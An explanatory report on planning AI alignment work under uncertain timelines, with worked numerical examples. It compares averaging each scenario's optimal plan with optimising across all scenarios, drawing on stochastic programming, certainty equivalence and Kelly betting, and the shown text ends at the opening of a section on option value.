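# Is weighting per-scenario optimal plans a sound way to plan alignment work when AI timelines are uncertain?

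## What is a blend of plans for different AI deadlines?

AI alignment is the work of making advanced AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of this work has to produce results before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, and nobody knows when that will happen. A laboratory, a funder or a student choosing a degree has to plan for a date that may be one year away or fifty. A natural approach is to blend plans, which means working out the best plan for each possible date and then averaging those plans, with more weight on the likelier dates. The alternative is to use the same dates and probabilities to find the one course of action that does best across all the dates together. The two methods sometimes give the same answer, but often they do not.

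### Timelines and deadlines

"AI timelines" are the length of time until AI reaches some transformative level. Since the evidence does not settle the date, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over possible dates. The philosopher Toby Ord's distribution is very wide. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord (2026) put the median at 2038 and gave an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Ord was forecasting the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

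Ord gives two reasons for such breadth. The first is that well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone who makes a narrow forecast is assuming that they see more clearly than most of those people. The second is that even forecasters known for short or long timelines have wide distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure in the short-timelines camp, had a wide distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

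These numbers can change quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Until then, even the most bullish of them had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. They also put a 35–65% chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. They were moved most by a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI was already speeding up work at the AI company Anthropic.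 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) did not move as far, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Ord and the AI Futures Project forecast different events, and neither is quite the one a planner needs. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen things that people may be counting down to, including a system with particular capabilities, a visible takeover by AI, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The last is closest to what a planner needs. In this report, "deadline" means the date after which alignment work no longer affects how the arrival of transformative AI goes. That date may come before any dramatic change in the world. It may also depend on what people do, since the AI Futures Project assumes in its forecast that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

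A scenario is one possible course of events with a probability attached. Here it is mainly one possible deadline, but it usually also includes what the world is like by then. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects much the same leading companies, technologies and politicians as today; by 2035 there may be different leaders in the industry, a different balance between the United States and China, and a public with strong views about AI. A plan that suits one of these worlds may be useless in the other.

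### A team with two possible deadlines

Take a team of ten people. With probability 0.4 the deadline is two years away, and with probability 0.6 it is ten years away. The team can do quick work, such as testing the safeguards on existing models, or slow work, such as developing a new theory. If the deadline is short, each person on quick work contributes 5 units of value and each person on slow work contributes nothing, because the theory is not ready in time. If the deadline is long, quick work goes stale and contributes only 1 unit a person, while slow work contributes 3. (The numbers are invented, and any unit will do.)

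A scenario plan is the plan that would be best if one scenario were known to be true. Here, the scenario plans put all ten people on quick work for the short deadline and all ten on slow work for the long deadline. The blend is the probability-weighted average of these two plans, which puts 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 people on quick work and the other six on slow work.

This looks prudent because the team has work under way for either deadline. It achieves 20 units if the deadline is short and 22 if it is long, for an expected value of 21.2. Whether that is good depends on what else the team could have done with the same beliefs. Several other ways of choosing a plan are easy to mistake for a blend.

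| How the team chooses | People on quick work | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 4 | 21.2 |
| Plan for the median date | 0 | 18 |
| Bet on the likelier deadline | 0 | 18 |
| Draw a scenario plan at random, with odds of 0.4 and 0.6 | 10 or 0 | 21.2 |
| Score each option over both deadlines | 10 | 26 |

Planning for the median date means making the best plan for the date in the middle of the distribution. Here the median is ten years, so the plan assigns everyone to slow work and leaves out the 0.4 chance of a short deadline. A blend at least gives every scenario some weight. Ord objects to single dates because they hide the spread of possible dates. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, but his distribution also had a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of more than 25. In stochastic programming, the mathematics of optimising under uncertainty, the "value of the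 stochastic solution" measures how much is lost by planning around an average scenario, but a plan for an average scenario is not a blend either.

In this example, betting on one scenario gives the same answer as planning for the median, but the two can differ. In Kokotajlo's distribution, the most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030, with only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. A vivid scenario can easily lead readers to make this kind of bet. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described one possible future in detail in *AI 2027*, and later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. They had presented the scenario as a forecast and said explicitly that it was not a recommendation.

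A random draw has the same expected value as the blend here only because each extra person adds as much as the one before. The draw puts all ten people on one kind of work, while the blend divides them. If the first few people on a problem contribute most of the value, the blend has the higher expected value. The draw is better if a project yields nothing until the whole team works on it.

People who say they "weight by probability" most often mean the last row. Each person on quick work is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 units in expectation, and each person on slow work is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. So all ten should do quick work, although the short deadline is less likely. Here the team weights what the work achieves by probability, whereas a blend weights the plans themselves.

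### Maximise first or average first

A little notation makes the difference plain. Write p_s for the probability of scenario s, x for a plan, and f_s(x) for the payoff of that plan if s is the true scenario. The scenario plan x_s is whichever x makes f_s(x) largest. Then

- the blend is Σ p_s x_s;
- the optimised plan is the x that makes Σ p_s f_s(x) largest.

A blend is the probability-weighted average of the plans that are best for each deadline, whereas the optimised plan is the single plan with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. In the example, let x be the number of people on quick work. The payoff is 5x under the short deadline and 30 − 2x under the long one, so the average payoff is 18 + 0.8x, which is largest at x = 10. The optimised plan therefore averages 26 units and the blend averages 21.2, a blending loss of 4.8 units.

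The order matters because each scenario contributes only its best plan to the blend. If quick work under the short deadline were worth 500 units a person instead of 5, or only a tenth of a unit, the best plan for that scenario would still put ten people on quick work, and the blend would still put four people there. The averaging therefore doesn't account for how much is at stake in a scenario, or how much a given effort would change the outcome there (its leverage).

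The word "blending" in this sense comes from the mathematics of planning under uncertainty. Rockafellar and Wets (1987), in *Scenarios and Policy Aggregation in Optimization under Uncertainty*, began with a common practice in which analysts solve a small problem for each of several scenarios and then look for a well-hedged decision among the solutions. They called a weighted average of the solutions an attractive way to reach a single answer, since the separate problems are small and the joint problem may be too large to solve directly. But they thought it unlikely that the average would be close to the plan found by including the weights from the start. The average may also violate the constraints of the original problem. For example, if a scenario plan with a weight of 0.4 buys a building and the other plan does not, the average calls for four-tenths of a building, which may not be possible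 to buy.

### When the team can change course

So far the ten people have chosen only once. In practice they can choose again, and after two years they will know whether the short deadline was the real one. Their choice for those first two years is a first-stage decision, made before the uncertainty is resolved. Later choices, which can respond to what they have learned, are called recourse. A full plan is therefore a policy, or a rule for what to do at each date given what the team knows by then.

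Any such rule must satisfy non-anticipativity, which means it must prescribe the same actions in two scenarios for as long as nobody can tell them apart. The team cannot choose between quick and slow work now based on the deadline, because it does not yet know the deadline. Together, the scenario plans violate this condition, since each assumes the deadline is known in advance. Rockafellar and Wets fix this by grouping the scenarios that the planner cannot tell apart at each date and averaging the scenario plans within each group. At the start both deadlines are in one group, so the blend is four people on quick work and six on slow. After two years without a deadline, only the long scenario remains, and the blend follows the plan for that scenario.

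The optimised policy is the rule for acting over time that maximises expected value across all scenarios, using at each date only what is known by then. Suppose that someone who does quick work for two years and then switches to slow work contributes 2.5 units in total by the long deadline. Because of the late start, this is less than the 3 units from slow work throughout, so the best plan for each scenario is unchanged. Starting with quick work and switching later now has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.5 units a person, against 1.8 for starting with slow work. The optimised policy therefore puts all ten people on quick work for two years and, if the deadline has not come, moves them all to slow work, for a total expected value of 35 units.

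The blend gains from recourse, since its four quick workers also switch, but it reaches only 24.8, and its loss grows from 4.8 to 10.2. It commits six people to slow work from the first day because the long scenario's plan starts slow work then. That plan treats the long deadline as certain, so it keeps no one back. A team that knew the date from the start would average 38, only 3 more than the optimised policy. This gap is called the expected value of perfect information.

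In the example, the team never gets a warning of the short deadline. It learns only that an early date has passed without incident, which is useful only if the deadline is long. That is enough to change the first-stage decision, because delaying slow work does only modest harm, unlike delaying quick work. The example is therefore largely consistent with the objection that people planning for AI will learn very little in time to use it, as Ord suggests when he says the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until events are already happening and only knee-jerk responses remain.

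### What writers on timelines recommend

Ord's essay is the fullest recent case for planning with the whole distribution of timelines, but it does not argue for blending. It begins with two errors that Ord considers common in policy. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date one likes, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree. Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, when the world is least prepared, by giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their raw probability warrants, whereas a blend weights each plan by the raw probability of its timeline.

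The essay's other half is about late arrival. Founding a field, training students or completing a doctorate can take five years or more to produce results, and Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk undervalue such projects. Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. With even odds, it would keep half. Ord grants that direct work may be worth more now than later because so few people are doing it, and that this effect is sometimes the larger one. Even so, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. This judgment scores an option over all scenarios, as in the last row of the table. Ord also thinks the community as a whole should hold a portfolio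 of work aimed at different dates. There are many ways to choose the proportions, and Ord never proposes setting them by averaging the best plan for each date.

The closest published example to a blend is *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a guide for newcomers to the field. The reader writes down a credence for artificial general intelligence arriving in each of 2027, 2032 and 2042, makes a plan for each year as if that date were certain, and estimates how much each plan would lower the chance of catastrophe. The reader then picks the single plan with the greatest credence-weighted impact instead of averaging the plans. The guide suggests "blending elements" of the plans only for people who are averse to risk, and gives no weights.

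The recipe can go wrong if each plan gets credit only for the deadline it was made for. Scored that way, the ten-person team's quick work is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20 and its slow work 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the team correctly picks quick work. If the value of quick work under the short deadline fell from 5 to 4, the team would pick slow work, 18 against 16. But quick work would still be better, at 22, because it keeps some value if the deadline turns out to be long. One commenter on the post suggested comparing policies instead, such as a strategy for the years to 2027 together with an update if nothing has happened by then, which is much closer to an optimised policy.

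Mowshowitz similarly, but more bluntly, calls a plan bad if it presumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it presumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. This test is sensible but weak, because the team's blend, worth 24.8, and the policy of starting everyone on quick work and switching later, worth 35, both pass it.

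## When is the blend exactly the best plan?

The ten-person team lost value by blending, but for some problems the blend is the best plan available. Whether it is depends mostly on how the payoff falls on either side of each scenario's best plan, and the scenario plans don't include that information.

Rockafellar and Wets showed that a blend solves a problem in which the planner may act differently in every scenario, with full hindsight, and only the average of those actions has to match the plan. They called this problem "utterly different" from the one the planner actually faces. The blend is the best plan only when the payoffs happen to give both problems the same answer.

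### When every scenario has the same best plan

The simplest case is when every scenario has the same unique best plan. The blend is then that same plan, and because no other plan does better in any scenario, none does better on average. The probabilities make no difference, so a team in this position does not need to settle its disagreements about timelines.

The scenario plans have to agree from start to finish. If they share only their first step, a different first step may still be better because it keeps more options open. Each scenario must also have only one best plan. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the deadline comes too soon for any work to matter, and that otherwise the best number of staff is 80. If the deadline comes too soon, every number of staff is equally good, and the planner might write down zero. The blend is then 0.6 × 80 = 48 people. The optimised plan is 80, because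 the number of staff matters only if the deadline comes later.

### Equal curvature

Usually the scenario plans differ. Suppose that the loss from choosing x when x_s would have been best is ½H_s(x − x_s)². This is a quadratic loss, so a miss twice as large costs four times as much. H_s is the curvature, which sets how quickly value falls as the decision moves away from x_s. The expected loss is

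Σ p_s ½H_s(x − x_s)².

Its slope is Σ p_s H_s(x − x_s), and setting the slope to zero gives the best plan:

x* = Σ p_s H_s x_s / Σ p_s H_s.

This is also a weighted average of the scenario plans, but the weights are p_s H_s instead of p_s. If the curvature H_s is the same in every scenario, it cancels and the average is the blend.

With two scenarios whose plans differ, the blend is exactly the best plan only if the curvatures are equal. The best plan puts a weight of p_1H_1/(p_1H_1 + p_2H_2) on the first scenario's plan, which equals p_1 only if H_1 = H_2. With three or more scenarios, the blend can also match the best plan by coincidence when the curvatures are unequal. For example, if the best staff numbers are 20, 50 and 80, the curvatures are 4, 1 and 4, and the scenarios are equally likely, both the blend and the best plan are 50. But if the probabilities change to 50%, 25% and 25%,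 the blend is 42.5 and the best plan is about 40.8. So the blend is best for every set of probabilities only if all the curvatures are equal. Since forecasters can revise their timelines substantially within three months, a match that depends on today's probabilities is of little use for planning.

Suppose an organisation has to choose its staff size before it knows the deadline. The best size is 20 if the deadline is short and 80 if it is long, and the two are equally likely. The curvature is 4 for the short deadline and 1 for the long one, perhaps because a short deadline leaves no time to correct a mistake.

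| Staff | Loss if the deadline is short | Loss if it is long | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (plan for the short deadline) | 0 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 32 (best plan) | 288 | 1,152 | 720 |
| 50 (blend) | 1,800 | 450 | 1,125 |
| 80 (plan for the long deadline) | 7,200 | 0 | 3,600 |

The blend is 18 people too high because mistakes cause larger losses in the scenario with the smaller plan. In general, the best plan equals the blend plus the covariance between H_s and x_s divided by the average curvature, which here is −45/2.5 = −18. The extra loss is half the average curvature times the square of this difference, or ½ × 2.5 × 18² = 405. Because the difference is squared, a blend that is only slightly off loses very little.

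Curvature also scales with the stakes, so if everything under one deadline matters ten times as much, H_s is ten times as large. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that work against AI takeover has the highest leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct work doing best toward the short end of that range. If that is even roughly right, curvature would be equal across deadlines only by coincidence.

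Even with equal curvature, a limit on the plan can make the blend differ from the best plan. Suppose both curvatures are 1, so the blend and the best plan would both be 50 without a limit, but the office holds only 60 people. The plan for the long deadline falls from 80 to 60, which lowers the blend to 40. The best plan is still 50, which fits in the office. The blend is too low because the figure of 60 leaves out the 20 more people the organisation would have wanted for the long deadline.

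### Certainty equivalence

Economists call a version of the quadratic case certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon published the result in 1956. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, stated it for the first action of a planner who acts over several periods and can respond to new information. Under certain conditions, the best first action is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean.

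Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, describe when a planner can work in two steps, first finding the best action as though the future were known, and then replacing the unknown future values with forecasts. The planner can do this when the payoff in each period is quadratic, the state of the world changes linearly, and the random shocks are normally distributed.

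Blending the plans generally gives a different answer from planning for the average scenario, but the two coincide here because the best action is a linear function of the uncertain quantities. Suppose the best number of staff is ten for each year before the deadline, so a two-year deadline calls for 20 people and an eight-year deadline for 80. If the two deadlines are equally likely, the mean is five years, which calls for 50 people, the same as the average of 20 and 80. If each extra year added more people than the last, or fewer, the two methods would give different answers.

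In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, van de Water and Willems (1981) defined certainty equivalence as a blend. At each moment, the controller averages the actions that would be best if each possibility were known to be true, weighting them by how probable each possibility is given the observations so far. They proved that this blend is optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise.

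They preferred this definition because "replace everything uncertain by its mean" is ambiguous. Deadlines of two and eight years have a mean of five years. But the same scenarios can be described as AI covering a half or an eighth of today's remaining distance each year, and the mean of those speeds is 0.3125, which implies a deadline of 3.2 years. Averaging the plans avoids this problem, although the result still depends on how the planner measures a plan. If an organisation has ten staff today and the two plans call for 20 and 80, the average headcount is 50. Measured in doublings, the plans are one and three, and the average is two doublings, or 40 people.

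Certainty equivalence also means that greater uncertainty raises the planner's expected loss without changing the best decision. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture from an economics teaching site, shows this in a small numerical model, where the expected loss rises as the noise goes from zero to a high level but the decision rule stays the same. The same happens with the staff numbers if both curvatures are 1. The best plan is 50 whether the scenario plans are 20 and 80 or 0 and 100, but the expected loss is 450 in the first case and 1,250 in the second. In a problem like this, a planner would need to know only the mean of the timeline distribution to make today's decision.

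### Uncertainty about what effort achieves

Certainty equivalence applies to surprises that move the target. It no longer holds when the policy-maker doesn't know how strongly the policy works, as the economist William Brainard found in 1967. A Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), explains and extends his model, in which the policy-maker sets one instrument to keep one variable as close as possible to a target, and the penalty for missing is proportional to the square of the miss.

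For example, suppose inflation is 6 points above target, and each point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by either 1 point (weak policy) or 3 (strong policy), with equal odds. The best rise is 6 points if the policy is weak and 2 if it is strong, so the blend is a rise of 4. If the policy is strong, the blend lowers inflation by 12 points instead of the 6 needed. The blend's expected squared miss from the target is 20. Planning for the average effect gives a rise of 3 and an expected squared miss of 9. The best plan is a rise of 2.4, with an expected squared miss of 7.2. It is below the blend because the squared miss has nine times the curvature when the policy is strong, which is also when the smaller rise is enough.

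Uncertainty can make the best response either weaker or stronger than the one planned for average conditions. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* compares the best response to a shock with the response planned for average parameters, using a thousand random draws of the parameters. The best response is weaker than that plan when the strength of the policy is uncertain, but stronger when the persistence of shocks is uncertain, because a shock that turns out to be persistent does more damage if the first response is too small.

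An unknown deadline is closer to Brainard's problem than to Theil's, because the deadline affects how much a year of work achieves. The ten-person team's slow work was worth 3 units a person under the long deadline and nothing under the short one. Certainty equivalence would apply if a later deadline changed the best plan but not the loss from missing that plan by a given amount.

The curvature must also stay the same as the plan changes. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, considered a policy-maker who chooses emissions without knowing how strongly the climate will respond. In a two-period version of their model, averaging the best policies for each possible response gives the right policy today under two conditions. First, the policy-maker must either learn the true response completely by the next period or have no reason to adjust the later policy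 to it. Second, the marginal benefit of emissions today must be linear, so that the benefit has constant curvature. Lemoine and Rudik thought the first condition unlikely to hold and noted that most standard utility functions fail the second.

A staffing problem shows why the straight line matters. Suppose x people produce 60 ln x units of value under either deadline, but each person costs 1 unit under one deadline and 3 under the other. The best x is where the marginal value, 60/x, equals the cost per person, so the scenario plans are 60 and 20 people. With equal odds, the blend is 40, but the average cost is 2, so the best plan is 30. The blend's expected net value is 2.7 units lower. For any given number of staff, the curvature is the same under both deadlines, but it is much higher at 20 people than at 60, and the blend doesn't account for that.

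### Dividing a budget between deadlines

So far the plan has been a single number that could be too high or too low. A planner may instead have to divide a fixed budget among several kinds of work, each of which helps under only one deadline. (Work that helps under several deadlines needs a different calculation.) Each scenario plan spends the whole budget on the work that helps under its deadline, and the blend gives each kind of work a share of the budget equal to the probability of its deadline.

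Let b_s be the share for scenario s, u(b_s) the result of the work, and v_s the stakes, or how much a given result matters if s is true. The planner maximises Σ p_s v_s u(b_s) with shares that add up to 1. If the best plan funds every kind of work, a little more money must have the same expected value in each, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving some. So p_s v_s u′(b_s) must be equal across scenarios.

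With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of value, and the marginal value is 1/b_s. The best shares are then proportional to p_s v_s. If the stakes are also equal across scenarios, the best shares equal the probabilities, so the blend is exactly right.

This result is best known from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who bets repeatedly on the same kind of event and reinvests the winnings. The gambler's capital grows fastest in the long run if each bet maximises the expected logarithm of capital. If the bookmaker takes no cut, this means dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities and ignoring the posted odds. The odds don't affect the best split because they multiply the bet inside the logarithm, which only adds a constant: log(odds × bet) = log(odds) + log(bet). The stakes v_s multiply the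 logarithm from outside, so a planner can't ignore them.

Kelly used a logarithm because his gambler reinvests the winnings. He also considered a gambler who can bet one dollar a week but can't reinvest the winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Planning for transformative AI is more like the second gambler's bet, because transformative AI arrives once and gains can't compound over a long series of deadlines. A planner who wants to match shares to probabilities therefore needs some other reason to think that returns are logarithmic.

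Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, suggests that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success, because the difficulty could plausibly lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. The paper applies this to AI safety, comparing work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years.

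Logarithmic returns, though, justify matching the whole field's spending to the probabilities, including what other people will contribute before the problem needs a solution, so one team's budget may need to look quite different. Suppose two deadlines have probabilities of 60% and 40% and equal stakes, and other groups will spend 50 units on work for the first and 40 on work for the second. A team with 10 units should spend all of them on the first, which brings the totals to 60 and 40. If the team blends its own scenario plans instead, it spends 6 and 4, and the totals are 56 and 44.

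Cotton-Barratt's estimates, which came from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, show how large the difference could be. The researchers thought early AI was only about a fifth as likely as late AI. But they expected work on late AI to eventually receive ten times the resources, and thought an extra unit of work today would be somewhat more relevant to early AI. Multiplying their median estimates made extra work on early AI about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI. In a second model, which counted only how work today attracts more work later, work on late AI was more valuable. The numbers are more than a decade old and the individual guesses varied widely, but neither model supports dividing a team's budget in proportion to each scenario's probability.

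Returns may also diminish faster or slower than a logarithm. A common way to describe this is to let marginal value fall as b^(−γ). When γ is 0, returns are linear and an extra unit is always worth the same. When γ is 1, returns are logarithmic, and higher values mean that returns diminish faster. For any γ above 0, the condition for the best split is that p_s v_s b_s^(−γ) is the same in every scenario, so

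b_s is proportional to (p_s v_s)^(1/γ).

Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019) derived the equivalent formula for betting on horses, with the odds included, in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*. In a research budget, the odds correspond to productivity, which is how much work each unit of money buys. The table gives the best share of the budget for the first of two deadlines, which have probabilities of 60% and 40%. The blend would give the first deadline 60% in every cell.

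| | Linear (γ = 0) | γ = 0.5 | Logarithmic (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes and productivity | 100% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| Stakes three times as high under the second deadline | 0% | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| Work for the first deadline twice as productive | 100% | 82% | 60% | 46% |

With equal stakes, the best split moves from everything on the likelier deadline toward an even division as returns diminish faster. Higher productivity raises a deadline's share when γ is below 1 and lowers it when γ is above 1, because in the second case the more productive work soon reaches the point where extra money does more good elsewhere. Bleuler and colleagues show that as γ grows without limit, the gambler arranges the bets to pay the same amount whichever horse wins, which makes the worst case as good as possible.

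The blend can differ a lot from the best shares and still lose little value. At γ = 0.5 with equal stakes, the blend spends 60% where the best plan spends 69%, and loses only about 0.5% of the value. With linear returns, it loses 13%. If the stakes are three times as high under the second deadline, it loses about 9% even at γ = 0.5. A planner who is unsure how quickly returns diminish can probably accept a blend when the stakes are similar, but not when they are very different.

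### What averaging guarantees

The blend comes with a weaker guarantee in a much wider set of problems. Let F(x) be the expected payoff of plan x over all the scenarios, and suppose that the payoff in each scenario is concave. This means that the average of any two plans does at least as well as the average of their payoffs, as happens when returns are constant or diminishing. F is then concave too, because it is a weighted average of concave functions. Jensen's inequality extends the property from two plans to any number of them:

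F(Σ p_r x_r) ≥ Σ p_r F(x_r).

The left side is the value of the blend. The right side is the expected value of picking a scenario plan at random, with probability p_r for plan r, and following it whichever scenario turns out to be true. So with concave payoffs, the blend does at least as well in expectation as the random draw. This assumes that the planner can carry out the blend, which may not be possible if it calls for a fraction of something indivisible, such as a building.

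A random draw is an easy standard to beat. In the staffing example with curvatures of 4 and 1, choosing at random between hiring 20 people and hiring 80 has an expected loss of 2,250, the average of 900 and 3,600. The blend's expected loss is half that, at 1,125. But hiring 20 people, the scenario plan for the short deadline, has an expected loss of only 900, so an organisation that blended here would do worse than one that ignored the long deadline. Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the blend is no worse than the worst scenario plan.

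Fixed costs and thresholds remove even this guarantee, because the payoffs are no longer concave. Suppose ten people can work on two projects, each useful under a different deadline. Each project needs at least seven people to succeed, and is worth 100 units if it succeeds and its deadline is the true one. If the deadlines are equally likely, the blend puts five people on each project, and neither succeeds. Putting all ten people on one project is worth 50 units in expectation, even if that project is chosen at random.

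Fixed setup work has a similar effect. Say two deadlines are equally likely and each has its own project, which needs four people for setup. Each additional person adds one unit of value if that project's deadline is the true one. Ten people on one project then produce either 6 units or none, which is 3 in expectation. Five people on each project produce only 1 unit, whichever deadline is true.

These problems are worst for small teams. Suppose a team has 20 people and two projects that each need seven. With equal odds, the blend puts ten people on each project, and both succeed. The blended plan is then worth 100 units whichever deadline is true, twice the expected value of either scenario plan. But if the odds change to 80% and 20%, the blend assigns 16 people and 4, so the second project fails and the expected value falls to 80. A split of 13 and 7 would complete both projects.

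## Why can the best plan contain what no scenario plan contains?

In the staffing example, the best plan of 32 people and the blend of 50 were both weighted averages of the same two scenario plans, so different weights would have turned the blend into the best plan. In other problems, no weights can produce the best plan, because it includes something that every scenario plan leaves out.

Stein Wallace, who works on stochastic programming, explained this in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Operations Research, 2000). A scenario plan assumes that the planner knows the future. Someone who knows the future has no use for flexibility, so no scenario plan gives up anything to get it. If none of the plans contains flexibility, their average doesn't either. Wallace was criticising a common use of sensitivity analysis, in which analysts find the best plan for one set of assumptions, vary the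 assumptions, and trust the plan if it stays the best over a wide range. That range shows how a planner with foresight would behave, which may have little to do with what a planner without foresight should do.

### A product that no scenario plan makes

In Wallace's first example, a firm must decide what to make before it knows the demand. Demand for two of its products is uncertain but always totals one unit, so if demand for the first is 0.3 units, demand for the second is 0.7. The firm can also make a third product. The optimised plan consists entirely of this third product, even though no scenario plan includes it.

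Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm can make one unit in total. It earns 3 per unit on either of the uncertain products and 2 per unit on the third, which always sells. If the firm knew the demands, it would meet both exactly and earn 3. It would make none of the third product, because that would lower its profit. But it doesn't know the demands, and the model's rule is that it can't make more of a product than it can sell. Since the demand for either uncertain product might be zero, the firm can't make any of them, so it makes one unit of the third and earns 2. The blend is half a unit of each uncertain product, which breaks the rule unless the two demands are equal.

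Wallace cautioned that this result depends on the model's hard constraints. A real firm can usually make too much and throw away the surplus. Suppose the firm may overproduce, each unsold unit costs it k, and demand for the first product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the firm has already made x of an uncertain product, the next small amount sells with probability 1 − x, so its expected value per unit is 3(1 − x) − kx. The firm should make more of that product until this value falls to 2, at x = 1/(3 + k), and use the rest of its capacity for the third product.

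| Cost of an unsold unit | Third product's share of the best plan | Value of the best plan | Value of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 67% | 2.17 | 1.50 |
| Overproduction forbidden | 100% | 2.00 | Not allowed |

When waste is free, the blend loses less than 4% of the value and beats making only the third product. So the hard constraints are why Wallace's result is so extreme. But even without them, the best plan puts a third of the firm's capacity into a product that appears in no scenario plan, and that share grows as mistakes become more expensive.

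### The empty building

Wallace's second example needs no such constraints. A firm can put up a building for 2. The building earns nothing until it has equipment, which costs 2 if the firm buys it now and 2.2 if it waits until it knows the price of its product. The price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and an equipped building earns that price.

If the firm knew the price, it would build and equip at once when the price was above 4, and otherwise do nothing. It would never put up a building and leave it empty, because buying the equipment later costs an extra 0.2. The table compares acting with this knowledge to building now and buying the equipment later if the price is above 2.2.

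| Price | Best plan if the price is known | Profit from that plan | Profit from building now and deciding on equipment later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.2 | Do nothing | 0 | −2 |
| 2.2 to 4 | Do nothing | 0 | Price − 4.2 |
| 4 to 9 | Build and equip now | Price − 4 | Price − 4.2 |

With hindsight, the empty building is a mistake at every price. When the price is high, the firm should have bought the equipment earlier, and when it is low, the firm shouldn't have built at all. The empty building is still the best the firm can do without hindsight. There is a 76% chance that the price is above 2.2, and when it is, the equipment brings in 3.4 more than it costs on average. This is worth 2.57 in expectation, or 0.57 after paying for the building. The better of the two scenario plans, building and equipping at once, is worth 4.5 − 4 = 0.50, and doing nothing is worth zero. (Knowing the price in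 advance would be worth another 0.82.)

Because the price has a 5/9 chance of being above 4, the blend calls for 5/9 of a building with 5/9 of the equipment. If the firm can build this and its costs and earnings shrink in proportion, the blend is worth 5/9 × 0.50 = 0.28, which is less than either the flexible policy or the better scenario plan. Changing the weights can raise this to at most 0.50, by putting all the weight on the equipped building. Every average of the two scenario plans includes the same fraction of the equipment as of the building, so none includes an empty building.

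The flexible policy gains only 0.07 over equipping at once. The firm pays the extra 0.2 for equipment 76% of the time, which costs 0.15 on average, but it saves an average of 0.22 by not buying equipment when the price is below 2.2. The gain is larger if the price is more uncertain. If the price is either 0 or 9 with equal odds, the mean is still 4.5 and equipping at once is still worth 0.50, but the flexible policy is worth 1.40. If the price is certain to be 4.5, the flexible policy is worth only 0.30. The spread of prices therefore determines whether the firm should buy the equipment now or wait, whereas under certainty equivalence it made no difference to the decision.

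### The problem that a blend solves

Rockafellar and Wets warned about blends in a 1987 working paper, which a journal published in 1991. They accept that a planner might overlook a broken constraint if the violation is mild or happens only in a few extreme scenarios, but the blend of the two products breaks a constraint in nearly every scenario.

Even a blend that breaks no constraint solves the wrong problem, one in which the planner has hindsight and only the average of the actions has to match the plan. Rockafellar and Wets call this the "projected" problem. In the building example, a firm with hindsight could put up a whole equipped building whenever the price was above 4 and nothing otherwise, which averages 5/9 of a building and earns 1.39 in expectation. The blend of 5/9 of an equipped building is therefore worth 1.39 in the projected problem, but a firm that actually puts up 5/9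 of a building gets only 0.28.

The empty building scores 0.57 in both problems because it does not depend on hindsight. The blend therefore ranks far above the flexible policy in the projected problem but well below it in the real one. This is why Rockafellar and Wets used the blend only as the starting point for an algorithm that corrects it step by step.

### Option value

Environmental economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when someone should develop land if the development can't be undone and its future benefits are unknown. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both found that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back from an irreversible step.

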